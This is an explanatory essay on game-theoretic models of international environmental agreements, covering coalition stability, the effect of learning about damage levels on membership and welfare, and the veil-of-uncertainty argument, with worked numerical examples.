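# Uncertainty, learning and the veil of ignorance in models of international agreements

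## How agreement models work when nothing is uncertain

A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, and no court or police force can make them comply. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each member keeps it out of self-interest. Since the early 1990s they have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out how many states will join such an agreement and how much good it will do. Most of this work concerns pollution that crosses borders, especially climate change. Barrett (1994) built two of the founding models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and concluded from both that when many states share a resource, a self-enforcing agreement achieves little more than the states would achieve without it.

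Governments usually have to negotiate before they know how large the danger is. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, recalls that President George W. Bush cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" in 2001 when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. The European Commission acknowledged the same uncertainties but concluded that delay would increase the damage. Governments discussing limits on advanced AI face a similar difficulty, since experts disagree about the size of the risk and the evidence arrives gradually. To find out whether uncertainty helps or hinders an agreement, economists start from a simple model with no uncertainty, then change what the states know and when they learn it.

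### Why every state pollutes when it decides alone

Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, use about the plainest model that still captures the problem. There are N identical states. Each makes a single choice about its own conduct: it abates its pollution (q = 0) or it pollutes (q = 1). Q is the number of states that pollute, and each state receives

payoff = q − γQ.

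The term q is what a state earns by polluting, which the model sets at 1. The unit damage cost, γ (gamma), is the harm that one unit of pollution does to each state, relative to the polluter's private benefit from that unit. Kolstad derives this ratio by supposing that pollution earns the polluter c and causes every state a loss of b. Dividing through by c leaves γ = b/c. If γ is 0.11, each polluting state causes every state, including itself, a loss equal to 11 percent of what the polluter earns. The same formula fits any activity that benefits the state that carries it out and endangers all the others.

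The model restricts γ to values between 1/N and 1. If γ were 1 or more, a polluter would harm itself at least as much as it gained, so every state would abate without a treaty. If γ were 1/N or less, the total harm to all N states would not exceed the polluter's benefit, so even a world government would have no reason to cut pollution. Between these limits, polluting is in each state's own interest but against the states' common interest.

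With twenty states and γ = 0.11, a state that pollutes gains 1 and suffers an extra 0.11 of damage, whatever the other nineteen do. A state that decides alone therefore pollutes. All twenty do the same, and each ends with 1 − 20 × 0.11 = −1.2. If none had polluted, each would have had 0. Each unit of pollution does 2.2 of damage across the twenty states, more than its benefit of 1, but the polluter bears only a twentieth of that damage.

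### Solving the membership game backwards

The model treats an agreement as a two-stage game. First, each state decides whether to become a signatory or remain an outsider. Then the signatories act together to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Economists solve the second stage first, because a state cannot judge whether joining is worthwhile until it knows what the signatories would do.

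In the conduct stage, outsiders pollute for the reason just given. Suppose there are n signatories. Each signatory that pollutes gains 1 and does nγ of damage to the group, so the group abates if nγ is at least 1 and pollutes otherwise. With γ = 0.11, nine signatories would together suffer 0.99 of damage from each unit of pollution, slightly less than the gain of 1, so they would keep polluting. With a tenth member, the damage rises to 1.1 and the whole group abates. Only the N − n outsiders then pollute. Each signatory receives −γ(N − n), and each outsider receives 1 − γ(N − n) because it also gets the benefit of polluting. If the group is too small to abate, every country receives 1 − γN.

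The joining stage of the model requires a test of whether an agreement will hold. The usual test, which Kolstad notes comes from the theory of cartels, has two parts. A coalition is internally stable if each signatory does better inside than it would by leaving while the rest stay. It is externally stable if each outsider does better outside than it would by joining. A coalition that meets both conditions is stable, meaning that no state would want to change its decision given the decisions of the others.

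Only one coalition size is stable, the smallest whole number that is at least 1/γ, which Kolstad and Ulph write as n*. If a coalition is larger than n*, the remaining members will continue to abate after one state leaves. The leaver gains 1 by polluting and suffers only γ from its own unit of pollution, so members keep leaving until n* remain. If another state then leaves, the remaining n* − 1 members no longer find abatement worthwhile and also start polluting. The leaver still gains 1, but it now suffers damage from n* new units of pollution. That damage is n*γ, which by the definition of n* is at least 1. Each member is therefore pivotal, and stays only because the agreement would stop working without it.

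With γ = 0.11, 1/γ is 9.09 and the stable coalition has ten members. Each signatory receives −0.11 × 10 = −1.1. If a signatory left, all twenty states would pollute and it would get −1.2, so it stays. Each outsider receives 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. If an outsider joined, nine polluters would remain and it would get −0.99, so it stays out. If pollution is five times as harmful, with γ = 0.55, 1/γ is 1.82 and the stable coalition shrinks to two.

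| Twenty states | γ = 0.11 | γ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable coalition | 10 | 2 |
| Payoff of a signatory | −1.1 | −9.9 |
| Its payoff if it left | −1.2 | −10 |
| Payoff of an outsider | −0.1 | −8.9 |
| Its payoff if it joined | −0.99 | −9.35 |
| Total payoff with the agreement | −12 | −180 |
| Total payoff if every state pollutes | −24 | −200 |
| Total payoff if every state abates | 0 | 0 |

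Some agreements are too small to have any effect. If five states sign when γ = 0.11, nobody abates, and a single state changes nothing by joining or leaving. Kolstad and Ulph rule out such agreements by counting an agreement as stable only if any state would be strictly worse off by joining or leaving. Under the weaker requirement that no state would gain by joining or leaving, these agreements are stable. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that having no agreement at all is always an equilibrium under the weaker requirement, since it takes at least two states to start one.

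### The worse the damage, the smaller the coalition

In this model, fewer states join a treaty when pollution does more harm, contrary to what most people would expect. This is because a state stays in only if it is pivotal, meaning that the others would stop abating if it left. When each unit of pollution does great harm, two states already gain from abating together, so a third can stay out without ending the agreement. When the harm is slight, abatement is worthwhile only for a large group, and the agreement would collapse if any member left.

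The two-member agreement raises the total payoff by 20, against 12 for the agreement of ten, because each unit it prevents would have done more harm. But it achieves only 10 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation, while the agreement of ten achieves 50 percent. Kolstad and Ulph show that this share always equals n*/N, the fraction of states that sign. Fewer states sign when the possible gain is larger, so the agreement then achieves a smaller share of it.

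Signatories also get little of the gain. In both versions of the example, a member is only 0.1 better off than it would be with no agreement, while an outsider is 1.1 better off. Outsiders are free-riding, which means they enjoy a benefit without helping to provide it, and this explains why no country chooses to become the eleventh member.

Real environmental treaties often have many members. According to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average agreement includes 25 countries, and more than three quarters include more than five. These numbers conflict with the model less than they seem to, because a treaty with many signatories may still produce little abatement. Nearly every country signed the 1992 UN climate convention, which, as Finus observes, contained no specific obligations to cut emissions. In the model, only countries that change their conduct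 count as members, and large coalitions can form where there is little to gain from cooperating. A treaty that was both broad and costly to its members would be harder to reconcile with the model.

### What the result depends on

Finus lists the assumptions behind the standard membership model. States decide once, all at the same time, whether to join a single agreement that is open to everyone. Members act for their common good, and each government behaves as a single decision-maker, without parties or lobbies. The model also assumes that states that join will do what the treaty requires, so it covers only the choice to be in or out of the agreement, not the separate temptation to stay in and secretly cheat.

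The size of stable coalitions also depends on whether states face an all-or-nothing choice. Kolstad and Ulph report that when states can choose any level of pollution and all move at once, no more than three will join. When states can choose between only two levels, a stable coalition can have anywhere from two members to all N, so the model can show coalitions growing and shrinking as information changes. This model is somewhat artificial. Kolstad concedes that the result depends on states coming in whole numbers, and that no coalition would be stable in this sense if membership could vary continuously.

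Larger coalitions can hold if members react more harshly to departures. The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that the whole agreement lapses if any member leaves. With γ = 0.11, a coalition of all twenty would then hold, since each member gets 0 and a leaver would fall to −1.2. But the threat may not be credible. After one departure, the other nineteen would still gain by abating together, and Kolstad doubts that they would give this up just to punish the one that left. Finus objects that a theory in which everyone cooperates can do little to explain why states so often fail to. The cartel test assumes that the remaining members punish a departure only as far as this serves their own interests. This makes the incentives clear, though it may well be too pessimistic about diplomacy.

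### Adding uncertainty and learning

Suppose now that the states do not know γ when they begin. It may be low (0.11) or high (0.55), and they know only the probability of each. Kolstad and Ulph distinguish three cases by when the states learn its value.

Under no learning, states decide whether to join and whether to abate before anyone knows the true value of γ. Under partial learning, they decide whether to join before they learn the value, but signatories can then abate if the damage proves high and pollute if it proves low. The learning is "partial" only because it comes too late to affect who joins; the information itself is complete. Under complete learning, states know the value before they decide whether to join, and each possible value of γ leads to the coalition that the formula gives for it, ten members or two. In all three cases, every state learns the same thing at the same time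 and without error. Kolstad and Ulph rightly call this a very special model of learning, since real evidence tends to be ambiguous and some governments have it before others.

Uncertainty can also be either shared or distributional. Under shared uncertainty, the unknown quantity is the same for every state. For example, either all twenty have a γ of 0.11 or all twenty have 0.55. Under distributional uncertainty, the states do not know which of them will gain or lose more than the others. They might know that ten will suffer at the low rate and ten at the high rate, but not which states are in each group. Kolstad calls shared uncertainty "model" or "systematic" uncertainty, as in the title of his 2007 article, *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements*. He also calls distributional uncertainty "strategic" uncertainty. The distinction matters because the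 argument that ignorance makes states fairer negotiators is about ignorance of one's own position, and it has no obvious force when the outcome will be the same for every state.

### How information can harm a group

Knowing more cannot hurt a single rational decision-maker, a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell established in the early 1950s. As Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) restate the reasoning, a person can always ignore information that does not improve the decision. Economists call the change in expected payoff from learning the truth earlier the value of information. For one person who maximises expected payoff, this value is never negative.

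The argument fails when several people are involved, as *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) also stresses. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) gives a well-known demonstration with traders who own claims to corn that pay out in different weather. A simplified version has two farmers. The first will harvest 100 bushels if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the second the reverse, with both kinds of weather equally likely. If they swap half their claims before the weather is known, each is sure of 50 bushels. But if a forecaster announces a wet year before they trade, the first farmer has no reason to swap, and the second gets nothing. Each farmer could ignore the news but can't make the other ignore it, so the announcement destroys the insurance without changing the total amount of corn. Hirshleifer concluded that a community that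 dislikes risk would pay the forecaster to keep quiet until its members had traded.

Hirshleifer set out limits to this result. If the farmers have already traded, the announcement does no harm, and if it comes in time for them to plant a better crop, the larger harvest may outweigh the lost insurance. The result also depends on the farmers disliking risk. The states in Kolstad and Ulph's model do not dislike risk, so any harm there must come from how states respond to what they and others have learned. Kolstad and Ulph describe an earlier model of two polluting countries in which this happens. The country that learns it will suffer little pollutes more, and the country that learns it will suffer much cuts back. Each then responds to the other by going further in the direction it has already taken. Together, the two countries may end up worse off even though both know more.

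In the example of twenty states, a state acting alone pollutes whether γ is 0.11 or 0.55, and a world government would stop all pollution at either value, so learning the true value would not change what either does. Learning can therefore affect the outcome only through an agreement, by changing how many states sign or what the signatories then do.

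## Learning how large the damage is, before or after joining

In *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (2007), Kolstad studied shared uncertainty, in which γ is unknown but the same for every state, and worked out how many states sign under each of the three timings. Kolstad and Ulph then added the effect on the states' total payoff. Their result for complete learning came from the two-period model in Ulph's *Stable International Environmental Agreements with a Stock Pollutant, Uncertainty and Learning* (2004), while their welfare result for partial learning was new. They concluded that the prospect of learning usually leaves the states worse off, whether they learn γ before or after joining.

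In Kolstad and Ulph's model, γ has a low value, γL, with probability p and a high value, γH, with probability 1 − p. All states agree on p. The states are risk-neutral, meaning each cares only about its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Both values lie within the model's limits of 1/N and 1. Kolstad and Ulph also assume that the low, average and high values of γ would each give a stable coalition of a different size. Otherwise, uncertainty would make little difference to who joins.

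If n signatories abate, each of the N − n polluters earns 1 and does γN of damage to the group as a whole, which gives

total payoff = (N − n)(1 − γN).

Since γN is greater than 1, the total is negative unless every state abates, and each additional state that abates raises it by γN − 1. With twenty states, one more abating state raises the total by 1.2 if γ is 0.11 and by 10 if γ is 0.55. Suppose the two values are equally likely, so p = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and are not estimates of any real danger.

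### Deciding without ever learning

Payoffs in this model change in a straight line with γ, so a state's average payoff over the two possible values is the same as its payoff at the average value. Under no learning, the states therefore behave exactly as if they knew that γ was

average γ = pγL + (1 − p)γH = 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.33.

The formula for certainty now gives 1/0.33 = 3.03, so the stable coalition has four members. Three members would together suffer an expected 0.99 from each unit of pollution, just too little to make them abate, so abatement depends on the fourth. A signatory expects a payoff of −0.33 × 16 = −5.28, compared with −5.6 if it left and the agreement failed.

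The expected total payoff is 16 × (1 − 6.6) = −89.6. This is the average of −19.2 if damage turns out low and −160 if it turns out high. Without an agreement the expected total would be −112, so four signatories achieve a fifth of the possible gain from full cooperation.

### Learning before joining

Complete learning leads to the same coalitions as certainty. If damage is low, ten countries join and the total payoff is −12; if it is high, two join and the total payoff is −180. Before the level of damage is known, the expected membership is therefore six and the expected total payoff is −96.

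Compared with no learning, learning before negotiation raises average membership from four to six, but it shrinks the coalition when damage turns out to be high. The expected total payoff of the twenty states falls by 6.4, so the value of information to them as a group is −6.4.

The loss arises because the extra members join when they are least useful. If damage is low, the coalition has ten members instead of four, and the extra six are worth 1.2 each, or 7.2 in all. If damage is high, it has two members instead of four, and the missing two would have been worth 10 each, or 20 in all. The two cases are equally likely, so the average loss is 6.4. Counting signatures would miss this loss because it gives the same weight to a member who prevents slight harm as to one who prevents great harm.

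### The curvature behind the result

Kolstad and Ulph explain the same effect by the shape of two curves. Before rounding to a whole number of states, the stable coalition has 1/γ members. As γ rises, this number falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The curve is therefore convex, so the average of its heights at two points is greater than its height at the average point. Average membership with learning is the average of the two heights, and membership without learning is the height at the average γ, so learning raises average membership.

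To find the curve for welfare, replace n with 1/γ in the formula for total payoff:

total payoff = (N − 1/γ)(1 − γN) = 2N − N²γ − 1/γ.

The first two terms are together linear in γ, so learning does not change their average. The last term is membership with a minus sign, so if membership is convex, welfare is concave, and its average over two values of γ is lower than its value at the average γ. Without rounding, learning lowers the expected total payoff by exactly as much as it raises average membership. In the example, both changes would be 2.42, because average membership would rise from 3.03 to 5.45. Rounding to whole states changes the sizes to 2 and 6.4 but not the directions.

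The sign is negative because membership rises as γ falls along the curve, and abatement does less good at a lower γ. At any given γ, more members still mean less pollution.

As Kolstad and Ulph point out, the value of learning depends on how participation responds to news of greater damage. If the number of signatories were the same at every γ, total payoff would be a straight line in γ, and learning would neither help nor hurt. If more states joined as γ rose, the total would fall more slowly at high values of γ, and learning could help. In this model, fewer states sign as γ rises, so a higher γ means both more harm per unit of pollution and more pollution.

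### Learning after joining

Governments often sign a treaty first and decide how to act under it later, when they know more. This sequence is called partial learning. The flexibility seems to be an advantage, because members can respond to what they learn without renegotiating membership.

The condition for abatement under certainty determines what a coalition does in the conduct stage. A coalition with ten or more members abates at either value of γ. One with two to nine members abates if γ is 0.55 and pollutes if it is 0.11. A single state pollutes at either value. When states decide whether to join, they know how a coalition of each size would respond to each value.

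Suppose first that ten states have signed. Each expects a payoff of −0.33 × 10 = −3.3. If one leaves and damage proves low, the other nine stop abating, all twenty states pollute, and the leaver gets −1.2. If damage proves high, the nine keep abating, so eleven states pollute, including the leaver, which gets 1 − 0.55 × 11 = −5.05. The leaver's average payoff is −3.125, which is better than −3.3, so it leaves.

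The four-member coalition that holds without learning also fails. Its members would pollute if damage proved low, so membership matters only if damage proves high. In that case, if one member left, the other three would still abate, because each unit of pollution does them 1.65 in combined damage, more than the abatement cost of 1. The state that leaves saves that cost and adds only 0.55 to its own damage. The same reasoning removes members until two are left. If either of those two left, the other would stop abating even when damage is high, so both stay.

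With two signatories, all twenty states pollute if damage is low, for a total of −24. If damage is high, eighteen pollute, for a total of −180. The expected total is −102, the worst of the three timings. When damage is high, partial and complete learning give the same result, since two states abate either way. When damage is low, ten states would join under complete learning, but under partial learning there are only two signatories, and they do not abate.

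| Twenty states, p = 0.5 | Members if γ = 0.11 | Members if γ = 0.55 | Average membership | Total payoff if γ = 0.11 | Total payoff if γ = 0.55 | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | −24 | −200 | −112 |
| Partial learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | −24 | −180 | −102 |
| Complete learning | 10 | 2 | 6 | −12 | −180 | −96 |
| No learning | 4 | 4 | 4 | −19.2 | −160 | −89.6 |
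| Full cooperation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flexibility does harm here because it weakens the penalty for leaving. If members can wait for the evidence, a country thinking of leaving knows that the others will carry on without it if the damage turns out to be large. They cannot credibly threaten to stop, because by then stopping would hurt them too.

The no-learning result requires states to commit to their conduct before they know how large the damage is, and to stick to it afterwards. In the example, the four signatories would regret this if damage proved low, since four states gain nothing from abating together when γ is 0.11. If damage proved high, each would want to leave, since the other three would still find abatement worthwhile. A government that takes the expected total of −89.6 as a reason to negotiate early should check whether it can bind its later conduct. If it can bind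 only its membership, the partial-learning case applies, and the expected total is −102.

### When ten members survive late learning

Under partial learning, the larger coalition can also be stable if the states are confident enough that damage will be low. A signatory that leaves a coalition of nL members, the number that would form if damage were known to be low, always gains 1 by polluting. If damage proves low, all the remaining members start polluting too, so the leaver suffers nLγL. If damage proves high, the others keep abating and it suffers only the γH from its own pollution. It stays if the expected damage is at least as large as the gain:

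p × nLγL + (1 − p) × γH ≥ 1.

Solving for p gives the threshold

p ≥ (1 − γH) / (1 − γH + nLγL − 1).

A state that leaves gains 1 − γH if damage proves high and loses nLγL − 1 if damage proves low. In the example these are 0.45 and 0.10, so the threshold is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. At p = 0.5, the possible gain from leaving outweighs the possible loss. Once the probability of low damage reaches about 82 percent, the loss is likely enough to keep all ten members in.

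At p = 0.9, the average γ is 0.154. A member of the coalition of ten expects −1.54. If it left, it would expect −1.585, so it stays. The ten abate whatever they learn, and the expected total payoff is 10 × (1 − 3.08) = −20.8. (Kolstad and Ulph's Proposition 4 gives this second coalition the symbol for the smaller one, but the payoff formula beside it shows that they mean the larger.)

| Twenty states, p = 0.9 | Average membership | Expected total payoff |
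|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | −41.6 |
| Partial learning, small coalition | 2 | −39.6 |
| Complete learning | 9.2 | −28.8 |
| No learning | 7 | −27.0 |
| Partial learning, large coalition | 10 | −20.8 |

Partial learning now does better than no learning because the remaining members react differently when one leaves. Under no learning, a coalition of ten would lose a member at p = 0.9, since the other nine would judge abatement by the average γ and continue. Under partial learning, the nine will know the true damage before they act, and if it is low, which is very likely, they will stop abating. Each of the ten is therefore pivotal in the case that matters most to them.

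However, the coalition of two remains stable at p = 0.9, and if it forms, partial learning gives a total of −39.6, far worse than no learning. *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) assumes that states will form the larger coalition whenever it is stable, because every state prefers it. Every state does prefer it in the example: a signatory expects −1.54 instead of −2.07, and an outsider expects −0.54 instead of −1.97.

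But no state gains by acting alone to start the move from two signatories to ten. A third signatory would abate only if damage proved high, in which case abatement would cost it 1 and save it 0.55. With a 10 percent chance of high damage, it expects to lose 0.045 by joining. Each further state up to the ninth expects the same loss, and only the tenth gains by joining. Eight outsiders would therefore have to sign together, perhaps through a clause that brings the treaty into force only when ten states have ratified it. The model has no such clause, and Kolstad and Ulph report both stable coalitions.

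### Whole states and extreme probabilities

The larger coalition under partial learning exists because the number of members has to be rounded up. When γL is 0.11, the coalition has ten members instead of 9.09. Each unit of pollution causes them 1.1 in total damage, slightly more than the 1 at which abatement becomes just worthwhile. The extra 0.1 is the whole penalty for leaving if damage proves low. If γL were exactly 0.1, the total would be exactly 1, there would be no such penalty, and the coalition would hold only if p = 1.

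Small changes in γL can therefore move the threshold a lot. With γH still at 0.55, the threshold is 0.80 if γL is 0.111, because ten members are needed and the excess is large. If γL is 0.112, nine members are enough, the excess almost disappears and the threshold rises to 0.98. No government could measure a danger precisely enough to distinguish between two such values.

A high γH lowers the threshold more dependably, since a state that is badly hurt by its own pollution gains little by leaving. If γH is 0.99 in the example, the threshold falls to 0.09. The coalition of ten is then stable under partial learning even at p = 0.5, and gives an expected total of −100, compared with −175.2 under complete learning and −180 under no learning. Kolstad and Ulph assume that the average and high values of γ give different coalitions, but here both would give two members. Ulph and colleagues show more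 generally that partial learning does best as γH approaches 1. Partial learning can therefore work well if high damage would make states almost willing to abate without a treaty.

Rounding can also reverse the effect of complete learning on average membership, compared with no learning. Suppose that γ is equally likely to be 0.125 or 0.2. States that know γ form a coalition of eight or five, 6.5 on average. States that don't know it act on its mean, 0.1625, and form a coalition of seven. Learning therefore lowers average membership, whereas without rounding it would raise it. Learning still lowers the expected total payoff, from −29.25 to −31.5.

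The welfare result also has exceptions. If γ is again 0.11 or 0.55 and p is 0.99, uninformed states form a coalition of nine, and the expected total is −14.2 under no learning and −13.7 under complete learning. The low, average and high values of γ still give three different coalitions, as Kolstad and Ulph require. They treat the two curves as smooth, which they call "likely to be justifiable" when uncertainty is large, but this does not prove the result for every set of whole numbers.

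In *The effect of learning on membership and welfare in an International Environmental Agreement*, Karp (2012) examined cases where one of the two damage values is almost certain. According to Ulph and colleagues, he found that complete learning raises expected membership if high damage is very likely and lowers it if very unlikely.

In the example with p = 0.1, the average γ is 0.506, and uninformed states form a coalition of two, the same size as if they knew that damage was high. If they learn the damage before joining, the coalition still has two members when damage is high, but it has ten in the rare case when damage is low. Average membership rises to 2.8, and the expected total improves slightly, from −164.2 to −163.2.

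At p = 0.998, by contrast, uninformed states already form a coalition of ten. Learning cannot enlarge it, and in the rare bad case reduces it to two. Average membership falls from 10 to 9.98, and the expected total falls from −12.2 to −12.3. Kolstad and Ulph's assumption of three different coalition sizes excludes both cases.

These exceptions limit the result, but it doesn't depend on one example. When Ulph and colleagues drew 500,000 sets of numbers at random, risk-neutral states had their highest expected payoff without learning in 87 percent of them. That figure applies to the range they drew from and doesn't measure how often real dangers fall within it.

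### What the straight lines leave out

Limiting states to either full pollution or full abatement matters less than it seems. Ulph and colleagues let each state pollute at any level from 0 to 1, and risk-neutral states still choose 0 or 1. Because payoffs are linear, the last unit of abatement has the same cost and benefit as the first, so if any abatement is worthwhile, full abatement is too.

The model's linearity is a more serious restriction. In reality, cuts in a dangerous activity tend to become more expensive as they deepen, so governments that learned the true damage could adjust how far they cut. Kolstad and Ulph note that in earlier models with finer choices, learning changed what states did even when they acted alone or cooperated fully. They deliberately exclude this use of information from their own model to isolate the effect of learning on the agreement. The model therefore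 includes the strategic harm of knowing more but leaves out most of the ordinary benefit.

Changing the example restores some of that benefit. Suppose the low value is 0.04, below the model's lower limit of 1/20, so that a mild danger is not worth preventing. A world government would then gain from learning whether the danger is mild. It would stop all pollution and get 0 if it had to decide without knowing, whereas learning the truth would let it allow pollution in the mild case and get a total of 4 there, or 2 on average across the two cases.

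States that rely on a self-enforcing agreement would still lose from complete learning. Under no learning, the average γ of 0.295 gives four members and an expected total payoff of −78.4. Under complete learning, all states pollute in the mild case for a total of 4, and two abate in the severe case for a total of −180, an average of −88. Learning avoids needless abatement in the mild case, but this gain is much smaller than the loss from having two fewer members in the severe case. With other numbers, the gain could exceed the loss.

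Kolstad originally stressed the benefit of flexibility, suggesting in his 2003 draft that learning could let members adapt what they do, which would make the coalition more efficient and cheaper and give states less reason to leave. He concluded in that draft that uncertainty by itself makes an agreement smaller, while learning may make it larger or smaller. The example fits both claims. Coalitions have six members on average when states know γ and four when they never learn it. When states learn it late, coalitions have two members, or ten if low damage is likely enough.

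### Uncertainty as disagreement

Several scholars whom Kolstad reviews expected shared uncertainty to delay cooperation. The economist Richard Cooper studied the history of treaties against the spread of disease and concluded in 1989 that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while costs were positive and benefits uncertain. He thought governments would find it hard to agree if they had different views of how their actions would affect the outcome. In 1988, Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett used ten statistical models of the world economy to study agreements on economic policy. They found that governments that negotiated from a wrong model could end up much worse off than with no agreement.

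These findings do not directly contradict Kolstad and Ulph, because they concern a different kind of uncertainty. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, all states assign the same probability to high damage and agree on what abatement would achieve. The governments Cooper studied disagreed about both the size of the danger and the remedy. Such governments might refuse to negotiate until the evidence had brought their views closer together, and learning would then have a value that the model cannot show. The model's result therefore gives little guidance about states that hold firm but conflicting views.

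Kolstad and Ulph report that Rob Dellink, Michael Finus and Niels Olieman made a first attempt in 2006 to test the result in an empirical model of climate change, and found limited support for a negative value of information under complete learning. Kolstad and Ulph's 2011 article drops the assumption that damage is the same everywhere, and later work allows for states that dislike risk.

Learning is also partly a choice, since governments decide how much to spend on research. *Endogenous Learning to Reduce Uncertainty in Climate Change* (Andre, Finus and Sayin, 2017) models states that can invest in reducing their uncertainty, and examines knowledge spillovers, where one state's research also informs others. The paper finds that if states cooperate on abatement, spillovers lead to larger stable agreements and higher global welfare, although they might be expected to encourage free-riding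 on research as well as on abatement. It suggests making research results public. Kolstad and Ulph's negative value of information is therefore a poor argument for secrecy. They compare dates at which every state learns the truth at no cost, and do not consider who pays for the research or who may see the results.

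## Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain and who will lose

In Kolstad and Ulph's model, pollution harms every state equally, but most real dangers harm some states more than others. Climate change may ruin harvests in one country and lengthen the growing season in another, and governments may know more about the total damage than about who will suffer it. Several economists and political scientists think this distributional uncertainty helps negotiators, because a government that doesn't know whether it will win or lose has no special interest to protect and so looks for terms that would suit any state. If they are right, states should negotiate early, before research shows which of them have the most to gain.

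### A moral test and a prediction

The argument resembles a thought experiment in moral philosophy. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a person judges the distribution of income impartially if he chooses as though he had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Harsanyi thought a rational person would then prefer the society with the highest average well-being.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls similarly imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or even their idea of a good life. Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls gave them no probabilities to work with. He argued that they would guard against the worst position, and would accept inequalities only if these benefited the people who had least. He also extended the thought experiment to international law, where the representatives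 would not know how large or powerful their state was.

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment, so it works even for people who know their own position. A rich woman can ask what she would choose if she didn't know she was rich. Her answer gives her a reason to think a rule fair or unfair, but no selfish reason to obey it.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how self-interested people could agree unanimously on a constitution. They pointed out that a constitution governs many later decisions, and that people really can't foresee which side they will be on in each of them. Someone who chooses a voting rule today will be in the majority on some issues and in the minority on others, so self-interest favours a rule that works tolerably well in either position.

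Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan developed this idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) credits them with coining the term "veil of uncertainty". In a passage Kolstad quotes, they argue that an uncertain person will tend to accept arrangements whose outcomes are "broadly acceptable, regardless of where the participant might be located in such outcomes". They thought the veil thickens as rules become more general and last longer. Most people can work out how next year's tax rates will affect them, but few could do so for a rule about how parliaments may change taxes over the next fifty years.

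The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international regimes, the rules and institutions through which governments deal with a common problem. In a 1989 article and in his book *International Governance* (1994), he argued that governments often cannot tell how a lasting set of rules will affect them, and that this uncertainty makes agreement easier. Kolstad and Ulph read his argument as partly about timing, since negotiating positions harden once governments know exactly who will win and lose. Some proposals for early agreements on AI rely on the same argument.

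Young's argument is a prediction about what self-interested governments will sign, and it doesn't show that the result will be fair. In real negotiations, the veil covers only what the parties happen not to know. Governments that are unsure how a changing climate will affect them still know whether they are rich, and the rich ones can use their wealth to get better terms. All of them also know that future generations are not represented. They might all sign a treaty that Rawls's imaginary negotiators would reject. Governments that knew their own interests might also all refuse a treaty that passed Rawls's test. An advocate of early negotiation can therefore claim that an agreement is more likely, but needs a separate argument to show that it would be just.

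Using the argument as a prediction also requires a precise statement of when agreement becomes easier. Kolstad finds Young, and Brennan and Buchanan, persuasive but notes that none of them stated the argument mathematically. This is difficult partly because game theory usually identifies which agreements would hold and offers little insight into how hard they are to reach. Economists who tested the argument had to replace ease of agreement with something they could calculate, such as the number of signatories.

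### Three countries that do not know their own stakes

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled three countries that can negotiate either before or after they learn how much each will gain from reducing pollution. They concluded that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more likely to be similar before they learn their gains than afterwards. Better scientific information could therefore leave the countries worse off.

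Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the model and wrote each country's payoff as

payoff = θX − x²/2.

Here x is the amount by which the country cuts its own pollution, and X is the total cut by all countries. The country's stake, θ (theta), is the benefit it gets from each unit of the total cut. The last term is the cost of its own cuts. Countries can choose how much to abate, whereas those in Kolstad and Ulph's model could only abate fully or not at all. Each further unit of abatement costs more than the one before.

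The three stakes add up to 1, so everyone knows the total benefit of a unit of abatement. Before learning, the countries also know the three values, but not which country has which. Suppose, for illustration, that the stakes are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and that each country is equally likely to have any of them.

A country acting alone abates until the next unit would cost as much as the country gains from it, so its abatement x equals its stake θ. A coalition counts the benefit to all its members, so each member abates by the sum of their stakes. Before learning, every country acts on the average stake of 1/3. Without an agreement, each abates by 1/3 and expects a payoff of 0.28. If all three sign, each abates by 1, for a total of 3, and expects a benefit of 1 minus a cost of 0.5, which leaves a payoff of 0.5.

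Behind the veil of uncertainty, the countries have identical prospects, so any terms that treat them alike give each an expected payoff of a third of the total. Each country therefore prefers the terms with the highest total for selfish reasons, and they have nothing to bargain over.

A country that likes the terms may still refuse to sign, because it may do even better if the others sign without it. If one country leaves, the other two abate by 2/3 each and the leaver by 1/3. Total abatement is then 5/3, and the leaver expects 5/9 − 1/18 = 0.5, the same as if it stayed. The agreement of all three, which economists call the grand coalition, is therefore stable only if an indifferent country joins, as Finus and Pintassilgo assume. Under Kolstad and Ulph's stricter test, which requires a leaver to end up worse off, the grand coalition would fail even before learning.

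Suppose now that the countries learn their stakes first. A country with stake θ receives 3θ − 0.5 in the grand coalition. If it leaves, the others abate less and it receives 2θ − 1.5θ², which is more than it would get by staying if θ is below 1/3. The stakes average 1/3, so if they differ at all, at least one country is below the average and leaves. Fujita likewise reports that even a small difference breaks up Na and Shin's grand coalition after learning.

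In the example, the country with a stake of 0.20 would receive 0.10 inside the agreement and 0.34 outside it. It would have to abate as much as the other members but would benefit much less.

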